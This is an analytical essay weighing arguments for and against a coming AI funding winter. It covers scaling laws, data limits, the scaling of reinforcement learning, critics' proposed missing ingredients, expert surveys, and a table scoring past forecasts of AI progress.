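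*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) showed that one of the correction's three estimates was also wrong, because the calculation behind it had stopped too early. That estimate implied about 70 tokens (words or word fragments) of text per parameter, while the other two implied about 20, the ratio used for Chinchilla. Models kept improving despite these errors, though they cost more than they should have.

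The alchemy comparison is older than the 2017 dispute. Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* quotes the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who wrote in 1977 that the alchemists' practical experience supplied the data from which chemistry developed. But alchemists were also trying to turn lead into gold, which no chemical process can do, and without a theory they could not have known that. AI developers could likewise improve their systems for years without knowing whether their methods lead to general intelligence.

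### Diminishing returns

The best-known regularities in deep learning are scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's error, measured as *loss*, to the resources used to train it. If a model gives probability p to the token that comes next, its loss on that token is −ln p, and researchers average this over a large body of text. A loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 5% for the correct token, and a loss of 1.5 to about 22%.

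Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes and found that, when compute is the limiting resource and developers divide it well, loss follows

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

where C is the compute used in training and C₀ is a constant. To halve the loss, a developer has to multiply compute by some factor k such that k^0.05 = 2. That gives k = 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million.

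Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, uses this figure in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) to argue that scaling is extremely inefficient. He notes that GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. By the formula, each step should have lowered the loss by only about 19%. Ord cites estimates that training compute has grown fourfold each year, while better algorithms have cut the compute needed to a third. Together these amount to a twelvefold increase in effective compute each year, so a millionfold increase would take between five and six years if both trends continued. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for each step, but in Ord's view they do not improve the exponent.

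The millionfold figure has a complication. Nobody could predict every next word in human writing, so some of the loss will always remain. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend in their curves, but noted that improvement must flatten out before the loss reaches zero. Hoffmann and colleagues included a floor in their formula:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the floor on the loss, and the other two terms are the loss added by limited model size and limited training text. Besiroglu and colleagues put E at about 1.82, α at 0.35 and β at 0.37. If a developer divides compute optimally between N and D, the loss above the floor is proportional to compute raised to the power −αβ/(α+β), or about −0.18. Halving the loss above the floor therefore takes about 49 times as much compute.

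This is far less than a million, but there may not be much loss left to halve. For Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula gives a loss of about 1.97. Only 0.16 of that is above the floor, so 49 times more compute would lower the total by 4%. The distance to the floor is uncertain. Hoffmann and colleagues had estimated the floor at 1.69, and the 0.12 difference between the two estimates is almost as large as the 0.16 left to remove. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns that a scaling law is a local fit to data, and that its slope can differ from one range to another.

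The strongest objection to the argument from diminishing returns is that small falls in loss can bring large gains in skill. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a hard question, and a new model raises the probability of the right answer from 1% to 90%. The average loss falls by ln(90)/1000, or about 0.0045. This is roughly a fifth of one per cent of Chinchilla's loss, yet the model has gone from useless to good at those questions. These numbers are invented, and extra compute may not improve the tokens people care about. Still, users noticed a clear difference between GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4, and Ord accepts that the practical value of AI may grow much faster than its technical scores. A loss curve therefore cannot show when useful progress will stop.

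### The supply of human-written text

The same formulas can be used to estimate when developers would run out of text. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with wide uncertainty. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model trained once on all of it would have 15 trillion parameters. Training it would take roughly 6 × N × D operations, or 2.7 × 10^28, about 1,350 times Ord's figure for GPT-4. If training compute had kept growing fourfold a year after GPT-4's release in 2023, developers would reach that amount in 2028. Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to use up the stock of text between 2026 and 2032.

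Running out of text would not stop improvement suddenly. In the refitted formula, the penalty for too little text is about 0.08 for Chinchilla and would be about 0.01 for a model trained on 300 trillion tokens. But the second figure assumes the formula holds for a dataset some 600 times larger than any Hoffmann and colleagues used to fit it. Text on particular subjects can also be scarce even when the total is large. The internet has far more text about popular films than about repairing a rare industrial pump.

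Training on the same text several times is an imperfect solution. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) reports that repetition raised loss by 2% to 4% in some experiments. A model trained without repetition would have needed much less compute to reach the same loss, because a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute, as in the Chinchilla example. The damage was worst at a moderate number of repeats and partly disappeared at higher numbers.

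Developers could also look for methods that need less text. Ord observes that people achieve general intelligence without reading the entire internet, which means that far more efficient learning must be possible. That is encouraging for AI in the long run, but it also suggests that current methods are missing something.

### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Developers have already found ways to improve models other than adding more text. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord writes that the growth of training on next-token prediction stalled, and that developers have turned to reinforcement learning since late 2024. Reinforcement learning teaches a model to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, which uses more compute each time the model is run.

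Ord doubts that this can replace ordinary scaling for long. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), he compares the slopes of OpenAI's published charts for a mathematics contest for strong school students. Letting a model reason with 100 times more compute raised its score from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times more reinforcement learning, the score rose only from about 33% to 66%, so going from 20% to 80% would take roughly 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

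Early reinforcement learning was cheap because developers used so little of it. In the first reasoning models, it added perhaps 1% to the cost of training. But a chart from xAI suggested that by July 2025 its Grok 4 model had used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for next-token prediction. At that level, using ten times as much reinforcement learning makes the whole training run 5.5 times as expensive. Ord expected perhaps one or two more affordable jumps in reinforcement learning. Models could still reason for longer, but that would add to the cost of answering every question.

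Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) disputes both parts of this argument. Ord's slopes come from a few points on company charts, and better algorithms can change them. In one published comparison, a newer reinforcement learning algorithm had more than twice the slope of an older one, although on much smaller training runs. The cost of running models also falls quickly. In April 2025, one OpenAI model needed about 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That December, another needed about 5 million. Each token was more expensive, but the total cost still fell to about a third. Epoch AI estimates that reaching a fixed level of capability becomes five to ten times cheaper each year. It cautions that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to be less robust, and that benchmarks may exaggerate their abilities.

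Falling prices are a good answer to Ord's worry about running costs, but a weaker one to his worry about the most capable models, because making existing abilities cheaper does not show that developers can soon achieve new ones. Achieving those depends on improving reinforcement learning faster than its compute costs grow.

### Compounding error

Another argument is that errors compound over long tasks. If each step succeeds with probability p, the steps are independent, and any mistake ruins the result, a task of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. A system that is 99% reliable at each step completes 100 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time. LeCun has used a version of this argument against LLMs, treating every token as a step.

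The same arithmetic can favour rapid progress. If each step is 99.9% reliable, the chance of completing 100 steps rises to about 90%. The number of steps a system can complete half the time is ln(0.5)/ln(p), where p is the reliability of each step. This gives 69 steps at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. The improvement would add less than one percentage point to the score on a test of single steps, but the system could complete tasks ten times as long. This is one reason researchers measure time horizons as well as accuracy on short questions.

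The independence assumption also leaves out error correction. If a system notices and repairs 90% of its mistakes before they do any harm, its error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. This works well in programming because a system can run its code, read the error message and try again. LeCun's version of the argument is weaker still because most sentences have many acceptable wordings, so a model that writes "large" instead of "big" hasn't made a mistake.

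Some mistakes are hard to repair. A system cannot take back a payment once the recipient has spent it, and a bad assumption in a business plan may not show for months. Correction can also fail because a system repeats its mistake, as when it misreads a contract and then misreads it again while checking its own work. Compounding error is therefore a stronger reason to expect trouble with long tasks that have no quick, independent check than with long tasks in general.

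### Mitchell's four fallacies

A more fundamental worry than cost or reliability is that researchers do not understand what they are trying to build. Mitchell thinks AI has gone through repeated springs and winters partly because people know so little about intelligence. She describes four mistaken assumptions that lead to overconfidence.

People assume that success at a narrow task is a step towards general intelligence. Mitchell cites the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. People also expect machines to find the same tasks hard that humans do, although walking down a crowded pavement has been harder to automate than chess. They name programs and tests after human abilities, so a high score on a "reading comprehension" test looks like proof that a machine comprehends. Finally, they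 assume intelligence happens only in the brain, when it may depend on having a body and emotions.

In mid-2021, Mitchell listed conversational companions among the technologies that had proved much harder to develop than many expected. ChatGPT was released the next year. Her other examples, self-driving cars and housekeeping robots, still support her point better. The fallacies help explain why optimistic forecasts fail, but someone who doesn't know what intelligence consists of also can't be sure that current methods lack it. Other critics name a specific missing ingredient, which makes their claims easier to test.

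### Four proposed missing ingredients

LeCun's proposed ingredient is a *world model*, an internal model that predicts how a situation will change and how an action will affect it. A system with a good world model can test plans before acting and choose the best. In a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, he proposed training systems on video and other sensory data to predict an abstract summary of what comes next. The summary would leave out unpredictable details, such as the movement of every leaf on a tree. He thinks text contains too little information about the physical world to teach a system a good world model.

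The best reply is that a network can form a world model as a by-product of prediction. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. They found that its internal activity recorded which pieces stood on which squares. When they altered that record, the network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. But Othello has 64 squares and fixed rules, so the result may not extend to much less orderly settings, such as a kitchen.

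LeCun would be wrong if scaling up LLM-based systems produced a robot that could do ordinary chores in unfamiliar homes about as reliably as a person. Even if he is right, a winter might not follow. The systems he proposes are also neural networks trained on large datasets, so the industry could keep much of its hardware and expertise. He has since founded a company to build these systems, which gives him a commercial interest in the question.

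François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, distinguished skill from intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). A developer can produce skill at almost any task by supplying enough training data or built-in knowledge. Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows. His ARC puzzles show a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second.

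Defenders of LLMs can reply that these models learn many new tasks from a few examples in a prompt. Scores on the first ARC set also rose sharply with reasoning models, and Ord finds that 100 times more compute at run time typically raises a model's score from 20% to 80%. Chollet's supporters can answer that using 100 times more compute is inefficient. But efficiency may matter less to customers than to theorists, since a developer who spends heavily to teach a system to read X-rays can copy it to every hospital. Clear evidence against Chollet would be a system that matched people at a kind of puzzle new to both it and its developers, with no more attempts or examples than people need.

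One argument that current methods are not enough concerns *continual learning*. An LLM's parameters normally stop changing once training ends, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that this is a large part of why LLMs cannot replace employees. People become useful at a job by building up context and learning from small failures, while an LLM begins each session with the same abilities. More training does not easily solve the problem, because adjusting the parameters for a new task can damage what the network learned before, an effect called catastrophic forgetting.

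Developers can work around fixed parameters. A system can keep notes, search records of its past work and read them before each task, and a developer can periodically retrain it on the experience of thousands of copies. Notes work well for facts, such as which client wants invoices in euros, but less well for skills that are hard to put into words, such as knowing when a client is about to complain. Employers could test the argument that current systems lack continual learning by giving one a single job for six months without retraining it. The argument would no longer hold if the system improved as much as a new employee and kept its old abilities.

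Gary Marcus, the LLM critic who expects spending to outrun progress, has argued since the 1990s that neural networks need explicit symbols. In one of his examples, a simple network is trained to copy binary numbers using only even ones. When it later receives an odd number, it gets the last digit wrong because that digit was 0 in every training example. A person would infer that the output equals the input, and a symbolic program can express that rule with a variable, so that it works for any number. Marcus concludes that neural networks will keep making strange mistakes on cases unlike their training data until developers combine them with symbolic methods.

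Developers have already begun to combine neural networks with symbolic tools. Many LLMs can write a short program, run it and use the result, which lets them apply rules exactly to problems they can express as code. Marcus regards such combinations as support for his view. He may well be right, but companies already sell these systems, so the need for symbols is a poor reason to expect a winter. A fair test of his claim about networks would exclude the tools. A network that learned a rule from short inputs and applied it without error to inputs many times longer would be doing what Marcus thinks it cannot.

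### The bitter lesson

Supporters of scaling often answer these critics with "The Bitter Lesson", a short 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton argued that in 70 years of AI research, general methods that use growing compute had beaten methods that relied on human knowledge. Chess programs based on massive search defeated programs built around an expert's understanding of the game, and much the same happened in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each case, building in human knowledge helped at first and satisfied the researchers, but later held progress back. Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit.

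On this view, Marcus's symbols look like another human design that compute will make unnecessary. The Cyc project, which spent decades adding facts by hand, is a good example of what Sutton warned against. But the essay generalises from a handful of successes, and human design contributed to several of them. People designed the transformer, the type of network behind most LLMs. The lesson is also a weak objection to LeCun or Chollet, because a better way of learning from video or from few examples could be just as general and make just as much use of compute.

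Sutton himself does not think the lesson favours LLMs. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he said that LLMs learn to imitate what people say rather than learning from the consequences of their own actions. He acknowledged that they use enormous amounts of compute, but they also depend on human knowledge in the form of text. He therefore expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would be another case of the bitter lesson.

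Reinforcement learning partly answers this objection, because a model that attempts a problem and receives a score is learning from the result of its own action. But that learning generally ends before customers use the model, and it works best on tasks that a computer can score. Sutton's position supports the claim that LLMs are not enough, but it gives little support to the later links in the hypothesis, because he expects a better method to replace LLMs.

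### Formal limits

The strongest evidence that current methods are not enough would be a proof like the one for XOR. Miquel Noguer i Alonso and David Pacheco Aznar look for a general pattern in such results in *The Mathematics of AI Winters*, published in June 2026. They sort the ways a model can fall short into representational barriers (no setting of the parameters can do the task), computational barriers (no practical procedure reliably finds a good setting) and statistical barriers (there is too little data for any useful guarantee about new cases). They define an approach as being in a "winter regime" when at least two of these barriers apply under the same limits on data and compute.

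Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar treat this fragility as necessary but not sufficient for a collapse like those of the past, so its absence from current methods would rule out this kind of collapse. They think modern systems appear to avoid the winter regime, partly because scaling laws describe smooth improvement instead of a hard limit. Their framework, if correct, is evidence against the bitter winter hypothesis.

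The framework is difficult to apply, though. For the computational barrier, Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar cite a 1992 theorem by Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest about a network with two hidden units and one output unit, all with hard thresholds. The theorem shows that deciding whether any weights fit a given set of examples is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Results of this kind concern the worst case, and they still hold. Classical statistical guarantees are also still useless for very large networks. On a strict reading, two barriers could therefore apply to today's most successful systems. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar avoid that conclusion by pointing out that training works in practice, but their argument then rests on practical results, and the theorems add little to it.

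The rule that two barriers must apply is also a matter of definition. In the argument itself, any one barrier is enough to produce a corresponding failure. The claim that barriers are necessary also doesn't cover funding cuts with political causes, such as the limits Congress put on defence research during the Vietnam War.

The most relevant proofs about current methods concern the transformer. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed in 2023 that a standard transformer can solve only a restricted class of problems if it has to answer immediately, but that this class grows as the model writes more intermediate steps. With enough steps, it includes every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable time. These results concern what a transformer could represent, and they don't show that training will find the right parameters. Unlike the limit in the XOR proof, though, this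 one can be overcome by letting the model work for longer, which takes more computation.

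## Expert opinion and the record of earlier winter forecasts

Theory does not settle whether current methods are enough, so writers on both sides often cite what AI researchers expect. Surveys can show how common a view is among people who know the technology. They are weaker evidence that the view is correct, and very few have included questions about a winter.

### The 76% figure

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which held the 1984 panel under a slightly different name, surveyed its wider community for a report on the future of AI research written by 24 experienced researchers (AAAI, 2025). Of the respondents, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI. Doubters of scaling cite this figure most often.

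Press accounts usually attach the 76% to the whole sample of 475 people. The figure probably covers fewer, because respondents chose which of the report's themes to answer questions on. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other systems with bodies. If the share who answered the AGI questions was in that range, the 76% describes between about 150 and 260 people. *AI Perception vs. Reality*, the report's chapter on hype, warns of such self-selection among the 36% who answered its questions. That chapter also gives the sum of 40% and 29% as 59%, so its percentages are best read as approximate.

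Academics made up 67% of the sample and corporate researchers 19%. About a fifth of all respondents were students. Few could have worked on the largest models, because only a handful of companies train them. Most respondents therefore had less to gain from promoting scaling, but they also knew less about unpublished results.

Of those who answered the reasoning questions, 62% thought that symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of any system that reasons at a human level. Someone who believes this will naturally doubt that bigger neural networks are enough. The 76% therefore partly measures how many respondents already agreed with critics such as Marcus, and it adds little independent support to their arguments.

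"Current approaches" is also vague, since it could mean larger LLMs alone or LLMs with reinforcement learning and tools. The society ran the study between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when the first reasoning models were only months old, and respondents may have had different systems in mind.

### Doubting scaling is not predicting a winter

The AAAI question had no deadline and did not mention money. A researcher could answer "very unlikely" and still expect spending on AI to double, because LLMs could earn back their cost even if they fall far short of AGI.

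A few months before the release of ChatGPT, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) surveyed specialists in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers can handle human language. Only about 17% agreed that scaled-up versions of existing techniques would solve practically any important problem in their field. About 30% expected an "NLP winter" within ten years, with funding and jobs falling by at least half from their peak, and about 62% expected one within thirty years.

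Roughly 83% did not accept the claim about scaling, and roughly 70% did not expect a winter within a decade, so at least about 53% of the sample neither accepted the claim nor expected a winter that soon. The decade ends in 2032, so the roughly 30% who expected a winter may still be right.

The AAAI report comes closer to a winter forecast in its chapter on hype, chaired by Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT. The chapter argues that every hype bubble bursts, because hype by definition goes beyond reality, and that past bursts have dried up funding for all or part of AI. Of those who answered its questions, 79% disagreed that public perception of AI matches reality. Asked how the mismatch was hindering research, 74% chose the answer that hype was steering its direction.

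This is decent evidence that many researchers think AI is oversold. But the argument from the meaning of "hype" is weaker than it appears, because expectations that exceed reality may eventually be met, and even if they fall, the definition doesn't determine how much funding will be lost. The chapter itself uses the "hype cycle" of Gartner, a business research firm, in which a "plateau of productivity" follows a "trough of disillusionment". Gartner estimated in November 2024 that hype about generative AI had just passed its peak, but technology companies increased their spending on AI in 2025 and again in 2026.

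People who doubt the present approach also generally don't want the field to shrink, and they often want funding for a different approach. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) reports that most AAAI respondents did not support halting AGI research. A companion project, CCC's *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (2025), held roundtables with researchers to discuss where the field might go next.

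### Surveys that ask for dates

In other surveys, experts estimate when AI will reach a given level of ability, which at least shows whether they expect a long stall. Their answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in 2023, collected forecasts from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every possible task by 2047, but the 50% date for the automation of every occupation was 2116. Occupations are made of tasks, so it is hard to see why the dates should be 69 years apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites this gap and adds that experts have no track record on AGI itself, which makes it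 hard to tell whose probabilities to trust.

Using the 2047 date as evidence against a winter is also problematic because the survey asked respondents to assume that science would continue undisrupted. A collapse in research funding would arguably count as a disruption, so the answers describe how fast AI would advance if funding did not collapse.

Forecast dates have also shifted with the news. Müller and Bostrom (2025), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, report a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median respondent gave even odds of human-level AI by some point in the 2040s. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) put the 50% date at 2060, using answers from late 2019. Among respondents in that study who had also answered a 2016 survey, the combined date moved from 2062 to 2076, though the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant. AI Impacts' surveys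 gave 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. If one year of impressive products can bring the forecast forward by 13 years, a few disappointing years could presumably push it back as far.

Large surveys can be out of date by the time they are published. In *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, AlexChalk (2025) asked an online forum for newer results. Katja Grace of AI Impacts replied at the end of July 2025 that the results of the 2024 survey should be out soon. The answers were then at least seven months old.

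The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, avoids some of this by questioning the same panel repeatedly. In 2025 its median expert expected AI to matter about as much by 2040 as a "technology of the century". But the experts disagreed widely about whether AI would by then solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of unsolved questions in mathematics. A quarter of them gave this an 81% chance, while another quarter gave it only 30%.

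The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers to questions about AGI from April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming it does arrive by then, the experts' median date was 2050, which implies roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%). Superforecasters, people with unusually good records on other forecasting questions, gave a median of 2047 on the same assumption.

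These forecasts are slow by the standards of the AI companies, and the institute itself has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This makes expert caution hard to use as evidence of a coming stall, since the experts have so far predicted too little progress on the questions that can already be checked. They could still be right about 2050, because good benchmark scores are very different from AGI as the institute defines it.

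A group that expected faster progress has done somewhat better over a single year. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the combined forecast from its 2025 survey was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. The survey's median date for machines that beat people at every cognitive task was 2030. People who fill in a forecasting survey for enjoyment are not a random sample, and one good year of benchmark forecasts is weak evidence for a date that depends on much more than benchmarks.

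### Where named researchers stand

Yann LeCun has been the most consistent doubter among prominent researchers. In early 2025, while still chief AI scientist at Meta, he told AFP that making LLMs bigger would not be enough to produce human-level AI (Fortune, 2025). Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026) shows that he still held this view in September 2026. Stuart Russell of Berkeley, a member of the AAAI panel, said the huge investments in scaling had "always seemed to me to be misplaced" (Landymore, *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions*).

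Both statements are about insufficiency. LeCun wants a different kind of neural network, and Russell is better known for warning that AI may become too powerful to control. Graziani and Marcus go further. Graziani expects a winter, and Marcus thinks that progress cannot keep up with spending.

Others think a stall is possible but unlikely. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, took this view, according to press reports from January 2026. Bengio has spent recent years warning about the dangers of advanced AI, so he has little reason to promote the technology. But a stall would suit people with his worries, since it would give them more time to address those dangers.

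The leaders of the AI companies expect rapid progress rather than a winter. Fortune quoted Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that AGI "could come as early as 2026", and Sam Altman of OpenAI as writing that systems that start to point to AGI "are coming into view". In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that AI systems across the industry were starting to contribute to their own improvement. Both men see unreleased models before outsiders do. They also need investors to keep paying for data centres, and Fortune noted that such predictions help to justify the expense.

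### Winter forecasts since 2018

People have predicted an AI winter throughout most of the deep learning boom. In May 2018 Filip Piekniewski, a computer vision researcher, published a widely read post, *AI Winter Is Well On Its Way*. He pointed to self-driving cars that were not ready for the road, including one of Uber's that had killed a pedestrian that spring, and to modest gains from rapidly rising compute. He wrote that a winter, like a stock market crash, is almost certain to happen but impossible to date.

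Others took up the theme over the next two years, though most made a narrower claim. Scientific American's *AI's Big Challenge* argued that current technology had shown nothing remotely approaching intelligence, and recommended that the United States stay ahead by developing AI that imitates human learning more closely. AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* (2019) collected published arguments that human-level AI would need "qualitatively new ideas". Neither predicted that funding would fall. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, and private investment in AI more than doubled in 2021, according to Stanford's AI Index. Piekniewski was right that self-driving cars would take longer than their makers promised, but investment shifted to other kinds of AI.

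In March 2022, Marcus argued in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* that scaling had improved the things researchers measured without producing genuine comprehension, and that returns might already be diminishing. ChatGPT followed in November and GPT-4 the next March. Both were much better than their predecessors, but they still made up facts, which was one of his main complaints. He was wrong about the wall if it meant that models would stop getting more useful, but he was right that unreliability would outlast the next round of scaling.

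Unlike most critics, Marcus also offered to bet on his view. In mid-2022 he proposed a $100,000 bet to Elon Musk that AGI would not exist by the end of 2029, but Musk did not accept. Musk would have won if AI passed at least three of five tests. These included understanding a film well enough to explain the characters' motives and working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen.

### Eden and Grunewald

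The most explicit exchange about a winter took place in early 2023. William Eden argued in a Twitter thread that one was coming, and Erich Grunewald replied in *The prospect of an AI winter*. Grunewald disclosed that he worked on AI governance and would probably lose his job in a winter, though he thought a winter would be much better for the world than some of the alternatives.

Eden thought that computer chips had little room left to improve. Grunewald answered that people had for years been announcing the end of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. At the end of 2019, users of the forecasting site Metaculus had given Moore's law a 58% chance of ending by 2025. By 2023, Grunewald thought the right figure was a few per cent at most.

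Eden also argued that the parts of the economy that could use answers that were only 99% correct are not where most of the value lies. Grunewald accepted that a model's newest abilities are unreliable, but thought that older ones become dependable as models improve. An early version of GPT-3 had failed all 50 attempts to sort a list of ten single-digit numbers. When Grunewald tried the same task on ChatGPT two years later, it succeeded in all five attempts. This illustrates his point but is weak evidence for it, because the test was tiny and ordinary software does the task perfectly.

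Eden cited estimates that a ChatGPT query cost three to five times as much as a Google search, which he considered hopeless for a search business. Chips were then doubling in performance per dollar about every two years, and Grunewald calculated that this alone would close the gap in three to six years. His estimate was too cautious because algorithms were improving too. According to the Epoch AI estimate in the previous section, better algorithms have helped to make a fixed level of capability several times cheaper each year. This part of Eden's argument therefore weakened quickly.

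Grunewald put the chance of a winter by 2030 at 5%, and defined a winter as a fall of at least 50% in annual global investment in AI. If the field has had one real winter in the roughly 70 years since it began in 1956, the chance that another begins in any given seven-year period is about 10%. If it has had two, the chance is about 18%. His 5% is lower than either, which requires some confidence that this boom differs from the earlier ones. He thought it did, because AI products now worked well enough for people to pay for them.

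His own comparisons show that the threshold is awkward. Corporate investment in AI apparently fell by 49% between 2014 and 2015, one percentage point short of his threshold, and nobody now calls 2015 an AI winter. He also cited self-driving cars as a case where expectations collapsed but investment did not, pointing to more than $12 billion of funding in 2021. But those figures stopped too early to reflect the closure of Argo AI, a self-driving company backed by Ford and Volkswagen, in October 2022, five months before he wrote.

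A single outcome can't prove a 5% forecast wrong, but it can earn the forecast a poor score. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), where lower is better. Grunewald will score (0.05 − 1)², or about 0.90, if a winter comes by 2030, and 0.0025 if none does. A 50% forecast would score 0.25 either way.

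### From the "scaling wall" to GPT-5

In November 2024 The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg each reported that the newest and largest models were improving less than their developers had hoped. These reports were behind Sparks's warning of a third winter. Altman responded online that "there is no wall". The next month OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model that did far better than its predecessors on mathematics and programming tests. The reporters seem to have been right about next-token training, since Ord also finds that gains from it stalled around then, but AI as a whole had not stalled, as some readers concluded.

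Thane Ruthenis, a writer on the forum LessWrong, published a more careful "bear case" in March 2025. Ruthenis expected that no known way of improving AI would lead to AGI, and that AGI would probably not arrive before 2030 and perhaps not until well into the 2030s. Ruthenis also expected reinforcement learning to produce reliable tools for particular tasks, mostly those whose answers are easy to check. In the comments, Ruthenis added that more training would let AI agents handle only slightly longer tasks, at steeply rising cost. Ruthenis expected rival views to look much less plausible by the end of 2025.

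Ruthenis predicted that current methods would prove insufficient and that progress would partly stall, without a winter. Ruthenis still thought AGI was probably no more than 5 to 15 years away, and admitted to "nagging doubts" about whether the forecast had been reasoned backwards from a wish for AI to be weaker. Two readers put the chance that the overall picture was right at about 60% and 70%. Another praised the dated predictions but wanted a probability for each.

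The evidence so far is against the claim about longer tasks. METR, a research group that measures AI capability, found that the length of tasks leading models could complete half the time grew from about an hour in early 2025 to about twelve hours a year later. Ruthenis had already argued that METR's tasks come in unusually tidy settings, where solving the problem properly is often the easiest thing to do, and that real work is messier. If that objection is right, the same models should disappoint people who use them in ordinary jobs, which trials can check. The claim about AGI remains open.

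OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 after more than two years of anticipation, and many users were disappointed. A fault on the first day sent some questions to the wrong version of the model, and the company restored an older model after users complained about its removal. Marcus called GPT-5 overdue and overhyped, and Cal Newport asked in the New Yorker what would happen if AI did not get much better. The MIT project's claim about failing company pilots appeared the same month, and some AI shares fell. By METR's measurements, though, a rival model released that November could complete tasks about one and a half times as long as GPT-5 could. Much of the disappointment was about how far GPT-5 fell short of what people had imagined.

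### Optimists and the score

Optimists have a long record of missed deadlines too. Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do, and Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation". In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. In April 2019 Elon Musk promised more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road the following year.

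The table scores forecasts from both camps by the same rule. Each counts as a hit or a miss at its deadline, or after three years if it has none. The three-year limit is a judgement call, and a miss under it means only that the event did not happen soon. For comparison, the table begins with Roger Schank's warning at the 1984 panel.

| Date | Forecaster | Claim | Deadline | What followed | Score |
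|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Simon | Machines can do any human work | 1985 | Brittle expert systems | Miss |
| 1967 | Minsky | AI substantially solved | One generation | The slump of the late 1980s and 1990s | Miss |
| 1984 | Schank | Disappointed companies will endanger AI's funding | None | The downturn from 1987 | Hit on the downturn, less clearly on its cause |
| 2016 | Hinton | Deep learning outperforms radiologists | 2021, perhaps 2026 | Useful scan-reading tools, but continued demand for radiologists | Miss on the first date |
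| 2018 | Piekniewski | A winter is on its way | None | GPT-3 and record investment | Not within three years |
| 2019 | Musk | A million robotaxis | 2020 | A small Tesla service in 2025 | Miss |
| 2022 | Marcus | Deep learning is hitting a wall | None | ChatGPT and GPT-4, still unreliable | Not within three years |
| 2023 | Eden | A winter is coming | None | Rising spending into 2026 | Not within three years |
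| 2023 | Grunewald | 5% chance of a winter | 2030 | Falling AI shares in late 2026 | Open |
| Late 2024 | Press reports | Larger training runs bring smaller gains | None | Gains from reasoning models instead | Right on the method, no general stall so far |
| Early 2025 | Amodei | AGI could come as early as 2026 | None, because of "could" | No agreement that AGI exists | Cannot be a miss |
| March 2025 | Ruthenis | No AGI from known methods, and only slightly longer tasks | 2030 for AGI | Much longer tasks on METR's tests | Open on AGI, poor on tasks |
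| August 2025 | Critics of GPT-5 | Progress is levelling off | None | Better models within months | Open, poor so far |

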